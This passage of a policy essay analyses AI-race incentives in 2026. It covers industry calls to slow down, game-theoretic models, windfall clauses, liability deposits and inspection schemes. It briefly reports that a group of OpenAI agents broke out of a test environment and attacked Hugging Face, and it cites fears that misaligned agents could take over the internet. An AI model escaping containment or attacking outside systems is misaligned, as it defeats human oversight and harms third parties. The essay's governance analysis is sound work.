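The heads of older companies have talked more about business. In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. Both described investing to avoid a loss, like the search company in the earlier example, rather than out of fear of domination.

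### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

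Over the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause was partial, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Five days later, it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

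Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay on September 6 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company but publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

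Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to hold the largest initial share sale on record. That makes his fear of the technology easier to believe than the stated fear of someone who kept working on it. He could also tell his colleagues why he was leaving, unlike Joseph Rotblat, who had to leave the Manhattan Project under a cover story. Coxon's resignation is evidence of the danger he saw, but it doesn't establish whether the companies were racing for money or out of fear of each other.

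On September 12, the leaders of four rival laboratories backed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later, Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called the essay's direction correct at 7 p.m. The same day, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

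Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

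Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not support a slower pace. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Zuckerberg argued each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, while Huang argued that market forces were enough. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies in the race, so a general slowdown could reduce its sales no matter which company was ahead. Zuckerberg's position is harder to explain by money alone, and Meta's own chief scientist had signed the July statement. But his position fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the leading state is more willing to pause than the one behind it. The four laboratories that Berkowitz calls the biggest supported a slower pace, while Meta, which isn't among them, did not.

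Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*, reports that Altman went further on September 14, promising to begin without new laws or an exemption from antitrust rules. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman also said that progress would remain rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be".

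OpenAI had another reason to hold back. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with that shortage gives up less by postponing a training run, because it can use at least some of the chips to serve paying customers.

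### What the American and Chinese governments say

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause on the day Coxon resigned. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The reason he gave is a pure matching incentive, so if he meant it literally, he should favor slowing down once China had verifiably stopped.

President Donald Trump gave a less specific reason. On September 13, he played down calls for his administration to intervene, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). That could express either a desire for lasting gains or fear of a rival. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge.

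Amodei is closer to these officials than his call for a slowdown might suggest. He wrote in September that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. With a nine-month lead, American companies could spend up to nine months on extra caution before they had to keep pace with China or fall behind. A longer lead allows more caution, so he also asked for tighter controls on chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, says the request covered chipmaking equipment, smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad. Anthropic had made a similar case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage.

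Chinese officials and state media saw an attempt to keep China behind. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attributed the American executives' appeal to a desire for market dominance, noting that their companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing share sales. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. Both articles appeared in a state-run newspaper, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to believe than of what its leaders think privately.

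Chinese officials explain their AI program mostly in terms of development. The government's 2017 AI plan described the technology as a new engine of economic growth and a new focus of international competition. It aimed to make China a world leader by 2030, and it also mentioned national security. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, who told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount". Gao thought rules should make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. An adviser's remark isn't government policy, and other Chinese officials put more weight on the risks. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them.

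Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company was after AGI, not quick profits, and that China should contribute to innovation after decades of benefiting from other countries' work. He described releasing models openly as more of a cultural act than a commercial one, and said it earns a company respect. These motives sound more like curiosity and prestige than gain or fear. DeepSeek's open weights fit that account, but companies that are behind also have selfish reasons to open their models.

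China's rejection of Amodei's plan doesn't show which motive its developers have. A Chinese company that wanted profits would refuse to slow down while American companies stayed ahead, and so would a government that feared American domination. The exchange also resembles Jervis's spiral, because officials in each country describe their own program as protection or ordinary development and the other's as a bid for dominance.

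### Which promises depended on others

The American companies made some commitments on their own and tied others to what rivals or governments did:

| Commitment | Who made or proposed it | Depends on others? |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause part of frontier training** | OpenAI, August | No |
| **Put off selling shares to the public** | OpenAI, September | No |
| **Write safety cases before large training runs** | OpenAI, September | No |
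| **Give outside evaluators access to the company** | Anthropic, then OpenAI, September | No |
| **Delay pre-training the next model by at least six weeks** | Anthropic, November | No |
| **Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research** | Anthropic, November | No |
| **Limit the speed of progress across companies** | Amodei, September | Yes, on rivals and governments |
| **Slow down by more than the American lead** | Amodei, September | Yes, on China |

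The commitments in the top six rows are real but limited, and those that would slow the whole race are in the bottom two. Umoh makes this point in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* about Amodei's September essay, where the limits on speed depend on coordination across the industry. By November, Amodei had added two voluntary delays.

Putting off a share sale can be expensive, but OpenAI may have had financial reasons to wait as well, since its operating loss in 2025 was larger than its revenue. Anthropic went ahead, selling $81 billion of shares, and began trading on November 19 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It announced the training delay 11 days later, too late to reduce the amount it raised. But investors had some warning, because Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, and AI stocks fell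 after his first call (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Neither company's decision about selling shares clearly shows its motive, because a company that fears its rivals also needs money for chips.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training, but nobody has shown that the delays measurably slowed either company's progress. That would require knowing how fast the company would have moved without the delay. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted the delay.

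Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company that releases its next model six weeks late might lose customers to a rival, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

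The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a model of AI progress, and Lifland considers its forecasts very uncertain. They also assume that Anthropic continues the wait, which it currently describes as an experiment.

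Anthropic might have paused anyway. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and would normally spend the next weeks refining them. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a sacrifice whatever the training schedule.

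Comparing released models can't yet show whether the leading American companies have slowed down a lot. If they have, open-weight models should start to catch up with them. But a model that Anthropic had begun pre-training in November would probably not have come out before 2027, so any effect of the delay would not appear until then.

### Applying the four tests

No major developer has verifiably stopped, so no developer has yet faced the first test, which is whether it slows down when its rival does. Anthropic delayed training about three months after OpenAI's partial pause, but outsiders couldn't check that pause, and OpenAI was still releasing models. The companies' statements suggest what they would do. Martin describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if an assurance would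 be enough, the game is a Stag Hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post explained Anthropic's position with numbers. Suppose the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. Suppose also that a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, and that each side is equally likely to win if both race. Anthropic's payoffs are then R = 90 if both sides slow down, T = 80 if only Anthropic races, P = 70 if both race, and S = 60 if only Anthropic slows down. The critical belief is 50%, so Anthropic would hold back if it thought its rivals were more likely than not to do the same.

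Another reader guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic gets there first. That would make T at least 99, and Anthropic should then race even if everyone else stopped and it cared nothing about profit. The guess is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public argument that more time would greatly reduce the risk. But it shows a weakness in the first test, because a company that trusts only itself can keep racing after its rival has stopped, and from outside this looks the same as greed.

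There is even less evidence on the second test, which concerns sharing the gains. No leading developer has agreed to pool its profits or its control of the technology with rivals. OpenAI's founders came closest when they planned a nonprofit that would hold AI for the world's benefit, but within two years they gave up on funding it as a nonprofit.

The third test is whether a developer slows down when it is far ahead. No American company is far ahead of the others, so only the lead over China is relevant, and Amodei says that is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size, if nothing else changed. His rule of slowing by no more than the lead is what we would expect from someone who fears being overtaken. The Trump administration says that the United States is ahead and still opposes slowing down. It may want the gains from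 winning, or it may think a lead of a few months is too short to be safe.

On the fourth test, no American developer has offered to accept a cap that would let China draw level. Amodei has proposed a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. But an equal wait for everyone would leave the leader's lead roughly unchanged, so a company that wanted to win could support the law too. Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, which would slightly reduce the leader's lead if the developer held the model back in the meantime. Anthropic's unilateral 14-day wait is the best evidence so far, although two weeks is a small part of a lead measured in months.

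### The critics and the companies' reply

Critics mainly accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they shape rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, a former Trump official, wrote on September 12 that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere, but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and he would revise them if they got in the company's way. He also argues that Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, and that Amodei would have delayed the share sale if he were worried enough.

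Other critics doubt that the companies' private conduct matches their public statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, recalled that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Berkowitz suggests a more immediate reason for the September announcements. Elections were 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a forced pause, so putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. If so, the companies were acting from fear of Congress rather than fear of a rival.

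In his earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" that makes restraint difficult. Quartz replied that he was describing a gold rush he was helping to lead. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei essentially commits himself to racing on the ground that others will go ahead regardless.

Part of Amodei's answer is the regulation he asks for. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from liability. A company that wanted to capture its regulators would probably seek a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. He also wants the government to be able to block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk, which could stop Anthropic's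 own models. The waiting period he proposes for everyone is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

The companies may still have a commercial motive, because rules that bind everyone can favor the leading company. Amodei claims that Anthropic has made sacrifices for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it had less choice than it appeared to. Both companies have at least partly met Sacks's challenge, since they delayed training before any law required it. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic's six-week delay will give the world less than a week of extra time, and a company racing for gains might accept that trade for a reputation for caution.

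## Policies that change the prize

If AI developers race partly for gains they can keep, they should race less when they expect to keep less. Companies or governments could share out the winner's gains or make developers pay for taking risks. Whether a measure also makes losing less frightening depends mostly on who gets the money.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. By cooperation they mean spending enough on safety while continuing to compete. One factor is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs R, S, T and P:

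| Factor | What changes | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | The company is more confident that its rival will hold back | Fear, if the game is a Stag Hunt |
| **Shared upside** | R rises | Starting incentive (mainly gain) |
| **Low advantage** | T falls | Starting incentive (mainly gain) |
| **Low exposure** | S rises | Matching incentive (mainly fear) |
| **Shared downside** | P falls | Matching incentive (mainly fear) |

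Trust can be enough to stop a race in a Stag Hunt, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Askell and colleagues note that in a game like Chicken, more trust makes a company less likely to cooperate, because it wants to do the opposite of its rival.

Fines and lawsuits lower both T and P, because they make carelessness less profitable whether or not the rival is careless too. Drug companies gain a lot by being first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

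### What happens when the winner pays the loser

In the earlier example based on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a safe victory is worth 10 to the winner (W) and −10 to the loser (L), and a catastrophe is worth −90 to both. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows what happens if somebody gives 8 to the loser, or takes 8 from the winner, or both:

| | W | L | Starting incentive | Matching incentive | Game |
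|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No payment** | 10 | −10 | 5 | 9.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **An outsider pays the loser** | 10 | −2 | 5 | 5.7 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **The winner pays outsiders** | 2 | −10 | −2.6 | 5.7 | Stag Hunt |
| **The winner pays the loser** | 2 | −2 | −2.6 | 1.9 | Stag Hunt |

If the winner pays the loser, both motives weaken. A developer no longer gains by racing alone, and the difference between winning and losing shrinks from 20 to 4. The critical belief is 2.6/(2.6 + 1.9), or 58%, so a developer races only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is higher than 58%. If the winner pays outsiders instead, the critical belief is only 31%, because losing is as bad as before. If an outsider compensates the loser, the fear eases somewhat, but each developer would still gain by racing alone.

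The winner must give up more than 5.3 of its 10 to turn the game into a Stag Hunt. If it gives up less, both developers still race. Giving up 1.1 would be enough if the risk of catastrophe were 9%, but the winner would have to give up 9.1 if the risk were 1%. Sharing therefore works best when developers already take the danger seriously.

### Windfall clauses

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The winning company would donate only once its annual profits exceeded 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It would give 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world product, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

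In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion, less than 10% of its profit. Donating that share would lower W from 10 to about 9 in the worked example, which isn't enough to stop anyone from racing. Even a company whose profits equaled all of world product would owe less than half of them. The money would also go to humanity in general, so a losing company would gain little.

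O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to help people who lose their jobs to automation, limit inequality and strengthen the expectation that companies develop AI for everyone's benefit, rather than to slow a race. To get companies to sign, they designed the clause to keep signatories competitive and always leave them a reason to earn more. For a company with a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their example, they put the expected cost today at about $650 million. They argue that directors could legally make such a promise, because American courts judge a decision by what it was expected to cost at the time. But a promise expected to cost so little is unlikely to change how fast a company develops AI.

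Bova and colleagues consider much larger pledges by adding a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each team decides how careful to be. In the earlier case, the leader is 0.2 ahead and considers its rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. It takes a 50% risk of disaster to stay in front, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If both firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents and the winner has to donate 62.5% of the prize, the leader can be completely safe, because the second firm would gain nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. The leader's payoff rises to 0.75 despite the donation, and the second firm's rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

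In this example, the clause makes winning less attractive, but a rival's safe victory is just as bad for the loser as before, because the loser values a donated dollar exactly as much as a dollar its rival keeps. The loser is better off only because the risk of disaster is gone.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that no firm is bound while its rivals are free. They find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, since they have more to gain from safety. Firms also rarely want to leave when they learn who is ahead, except for a leader so far ahead that it would have been completely safe anyway, because the clause only costs it money. In the model, a slightly smaller reward for winning makes the leader noticeably more careful. The results depend on the strength of this response, which may be weaker in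 real companies.

### Taxes and payments between countries

A government can tax the winner's profits as they arrive, even if the company has not volunteered to share them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall than a private promise, but they think persuading a few companies is easier than persuading a political majority. *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories make large monopoly profits.

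A tax's effect on a race depends on which profits the government taxes. A tax on exceptional profits does little to slow a company that is mostly protecting what it has. The incumbent in the earlier example earns 100 today and would earn 120 if it won and 40 if it lost. A 50% tax on profits above 100 would halve its gain over today, from 20 to 10, but it would still have 60 to lose. Its full incentive to win would fall only from 80 to 70.

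A tax that takes the same percentage of all profits wouldn't change firms' choices in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it reduces what a firm can earn by racing and what it would lose in a disaster by the same proportion. A tax whose rate rises with profits could make a difference, because the firms' choices depend on how fast their profits grow as their AI improves. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, that safety research advances at half the speed of racing, and that there is a constant risk of disaster whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Both firms do better by keeping to the pace of safety research if that risk is above 10% a year. If the tax cut the growth of after-tax profits to 10% a year, that would be true at any risk above 5% a year.

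A domestic tax does little about a race between states. If the American government taxes an American winner, the money stays in the United States, so the country's prize is as large as before. The government might even become keener for its own company to win. A state's prize shrinks only if the winner's payments go to other countries.

One aim of sharing AI profits, according to *Democratising AI*, is to avoid widening the socioeconomic gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag behind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that spreading the benefits internationally could make countries less hostile as competitors. The leading state or its companies would pay other countries after the technology had succeeded. This would lower W and raise L, as when the winner pays the loser in the worked example. But the race would slow only if the closest rival got a large share, and a poor country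 with no AI industry might need the money most. A payment designed to be fair could therefore do little to prevent a race between the United States and China.

### Owning part of the winner

Selling shares in AI developers can divide the gains from AGI before anyone has won the race. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a government, while encouraging people worldwide to buy shares. Foreign governments could invest too, according to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*. Investors pay up front, and the existing owners give up part of any later profits. Bostrom calls the proposal "basically the status quo", or at least partly like it. He considers it robust because it relies on long-tested property rights.

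A state that owned part of its rival's leading AI company would lose less by coming second, and its rival would gain less by coming first. But in the worked example, the game would become a Stag Hunt only if the loser owned more than 53% of the winner's prize, and few governments would sell that much of their leading AI company to their main rival. If the risk of catastrophe were 9%, a more realistic stake of 11% would be enough.

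Shares also give investors income without necessarily giving them control, as Anthropic's share structure shows. A company's home government could also seize foreigners' shares. Bostrom wants to reduce the risk of expropriation, but a government with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from the investors whose shares it seized.

States could instead own the developer together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice, and would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. If members shared both the income and the control, they would have less to gain by beating each other and less to fear from losing. The details are tentative.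 A powerful country could stay out, or leave when the project was close to success, taking what it had learned.

### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes. Unlike a tax on the winner, it doesn't reduce the profits of a developer that wins safely.

Ordinary liability takes effect after an accident, so nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe. A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $1 billion. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes. They also doubt that liability would have much effect if progress came in sudden leaps, because a company might gain a huge advantage before any court could act.

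Tan therefore proposes that a developer put up money before it deploys AGI, either in an account with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no accident followed.

In the earlier example of Tan's model, with a prize of 10 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 90, a state is 7 better off deploying first than coming second. If the state that deploys must pay a penalty of 35 when its system causes a catastrophe, its expected penalty is 7, which cancels the advantage.

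Tan sets a stricter condition: no state should deploy unless the prize justifies the risk to both states. This requires a penalty of twice one state's loss, or 180 in the example. A state would then deploy first only for a prize of at least 46.25, the point at which the two states together break even. In Tan's formula, the state pays the penalty only if its system goes wrong. Under the actual proposal, a state that deployed without a certificate would be certain to forfeit its deposit, so a deposit of 36 would have the same effect as a penalty of 180.

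Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but expects smaller deposits to help, particularly against severe accidents that people would survive. A developer that expected to dominate everyone else might still consider the deposit worth paying. A deposit is also much easier to demand from a company than from a state, which has no regulator above it.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the same example, developers stop deploying prematurely if the loser gets at least 49% of the prize, and this figure approaches 50% as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan suggests using a windfall clause to do this, but O'Keefe and colleagues' clause gives the money to humanity rather than to the loser. Paying the loser reduces the advantage of deploying first more than paying outsiders does, because it raises the loser's share as well as lowering the winner's. If the money went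 to outsiders, the winner would have to give away 97% of the prize to get the same effect.

### Penalties and rewards

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well. An unsafe developer is faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything. The payoffs in each round are the same as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

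Suppose the race is short, the prize is large and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers learn to be safe without any regulation. If it is below 33%, they are unsafe, and they earn more on average than if they were all safe. Between these limits, they would all do better by being safe, but they end up being unsafe. Regulation improves the outcome only in this middle range.

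Shrinking the prize makes little difference here. With the payoffs used in the paper, halving the prize would lower the upper limit from 77.5% to about 77.2%, and cutting it by 99% would lower the limit only to 68%. The cut reduces the prize by the same proportion for safe and unsafe winners, so while the prize is still large, the advantage of being fast over being safe is nearly the same as before.

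*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. A company might penalize a rival by reporting it to the authorities, or reward it by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the company itself. Penalties reduced unsafe development even when they slowed the company as much as its rival. But when they slowed the rival a lot and the company only a little, they also suppressed unsafe development when the risk was low enough that developers did better by taking it. Rewards avoided this problem, but they worked better than penalties only when they were large and sped up the recipient much more than they slowed the giver.

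The 2020 paper therefore recommends rewards when the level of risk is unclear, and penalties when it is known to be high. For AI, this probably understates the case for penalties, because the model scores each outcome by the developers' average earnings and leaves out any harm to people who aren't in the race. If an accident could hurt millions of those people, a risk worth taking for the developers could still be much too high for everyone else.

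### Whether the winner would pay

Relying on a payment after the race assumes that the winner can still be made to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company could use accounting tricks to avoid its windfall clause, or break it outright. Bova and colleagues add that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Enforcement could be difficult even against a winner without that power. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines what English courts could do if a company broke the clause, such as awarding damages or ordering the company to perform its promise.

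In the worked example, a developer must expect to pay more than 5.3 before it loses its reason to start a race. If it has promised 8, it must believe there is at least a 66% chance that it will pay. A developer that secretly plans to break its promise still has a starting incentive of 5, so it races whatever its rival does. An honest developer that expects its rival to cheat has no reason to start a race, but losing is as bad for it as if there were no agreement, so its critical belief is 31% instead of 58%.

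Shares and deposits help because they change hands before anyone has won. But they still depend on courts and governments that the winner can't overrule. That is a reasonable assumption if the winner is a company with a profitable product, but not if the winner has a decisive strategic advantage.

Money also can't easily make up for lost autonomy. Suppose that only half of the prize of 10 is money and the rest is power over others. A winner that gave away all the money would still have a W of 5, which is just enough to keep the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. The loser might also value the payment less because it had lost its independence. If it valued a payment of 8 at only 2, the critical belief would fall from 58% to 35%. Sharing profits should therefore do more to slow a race between companies than one between states that fear domination.

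A smaller prize may also discourage investment that would have benefited everyone. Inventors already keep little of the value they create, and AI companies use their revenue to fund safety research as well as larger models. Tan answers that the losses from waiting are limited and recoverable, while those from a catastrophe might be neither, so sharing too much is better than sharing too little. That argument is strong for systems that could cause a global disaster, but weak for an AI model that helps chemists find new drugs and poses little danger. Requiring developers to put up a deposit only for the most dangerous systems would not affect the profits from such a model.

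## Policies that reduce the fear of a rival

A government that expects a rival to dominate it needs a reason to think that holding back is safe. Inspections could show that the rival is not racing, and limits on what a winner may do could make losing less harmful. A government or company could also promise to hold back only while its rival does.

### Making defeat less terrible

In Papenhausen's model, suppose again that a safe victory is worth 10 to the winner (W) and −10 to the loser (L), and that a catastrophe is worth −90 to both (D). An agreement that protected the loser's independence might raise L to −2. The table shows the effect if the winner's prize stays the same:

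| Risk of catastrophe | L | Starting incentive | Matching incentive | Game | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | −10 | 5 | 9.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | None |
| **5%** | −2 | 5 | 5.7 | Prisoner's Dilemma | None |
| **20%** | −10 | −10 | 8 | Stag Hunt | 56% |
| **20%** | −2 | −10 | 4.8 | Stag Hunt | 68% |

At a 5% risk, both sides still race, as they do when an outsider pays the loser. At a 20% risk, neither side wants to start a race, and the agreement raises the critical belief from 56% to 68%. So a government that saw a 60% chance of its rival racing would race without the agreement but hold back with it.

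Two governments could agree, for example, that whichever gets superintelligence first will not use it to disarm the other or choose its leaders. The winner might be strong enough to ignore the agreement, but even a doubtful promise helps. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that the winner would keep its word, its expected L is −6 and its critical belief is 61%. The promise is easier to believe if the loser keeps some means of enforcing it, such as nuclear forces that the winner's AI can't disable.

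Shared control could reduce the fear further than a promise that a single winner could break. Two governments could build the most powerful systems together and design them to run only if both consent. As with a jointly owned AGI project, either government could still leave with what it had learned, and a disagreement could stop both from using the systems.

### Checking whether a rival is racing

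An imperfect inspection can still be useful. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is racing. Inspectors catch half of all racers but wrongly accuse one in ten rivals that are holding back. Out of 100 such rivals, 30 racers and 36 restrained ones would pass. If its rival passes, the government should lower its estimate to 30/66, or about 45%. That is below the critical belief of 56%, so the government holds back.

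The same inspection would fail to reassure a government that expected a worse defeat. This table keeps the risk of catastrophe at 20% and shows what share of racers the inspectors must catch:

| L | Critical belief | Share of racers that inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|
| **−50** | 29% | More than 75% |
| **−10** | 56% | More than 25% |
| **−2** | 68% | No inspection needed |

Making defeat less terrible can therefore make up for weak inspections, which matters because nobody yet knows how well inspectors could detect a secret AI project. Inspections can also raise false alarms. In the example, 4 of the 40 restrained rivals would fail the inspection, and the government would then race against a rival that had kept the agreement.

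For companies, the most developed form of inspection is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In his plan, evaluators from organizations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, according to Amodei.

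Evaluators with this access could probably tell whether Anthropic is delaying its next training run, which outsiders can't do. But this would mainly reassure Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI or Google by giving evaluators this access, so its own fear should ease only if those companies do the same. OpenAI has promised to, and Amodei wants governments to require it of every frontier company.

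Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but an evaluator invited by a company depends on that company's cooperation. A rival would also have to trust the evaluator. OpenAI might trust METR's findings about Anthropic, but the Chinese government has less reason to trust an American organization's findings about an American company.

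Governments would probably have to rely more on hardware. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping access to today's safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were being used.

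Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling, but a developer can much more easily hide a better algorithm. If the algorithm can train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the developer can stay under an agreed limit on chips and still race. The agreement would therefore need to lower its limit over time or also restrict some research, which is harder to inspect than chips.

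Some of President Trump's supporters also think verification could work. America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* argues that the United States could use technical means to make sure China kept an agreement, without "blind trust". The institute still warns that a deal could hurt innovation if it burdened American companies too heavily. Trump himself sounds more doubtful about inspection. He told reporters that it is very hard for someone to come in and get into the models because they are so complex, in remarks quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

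### The White House accord

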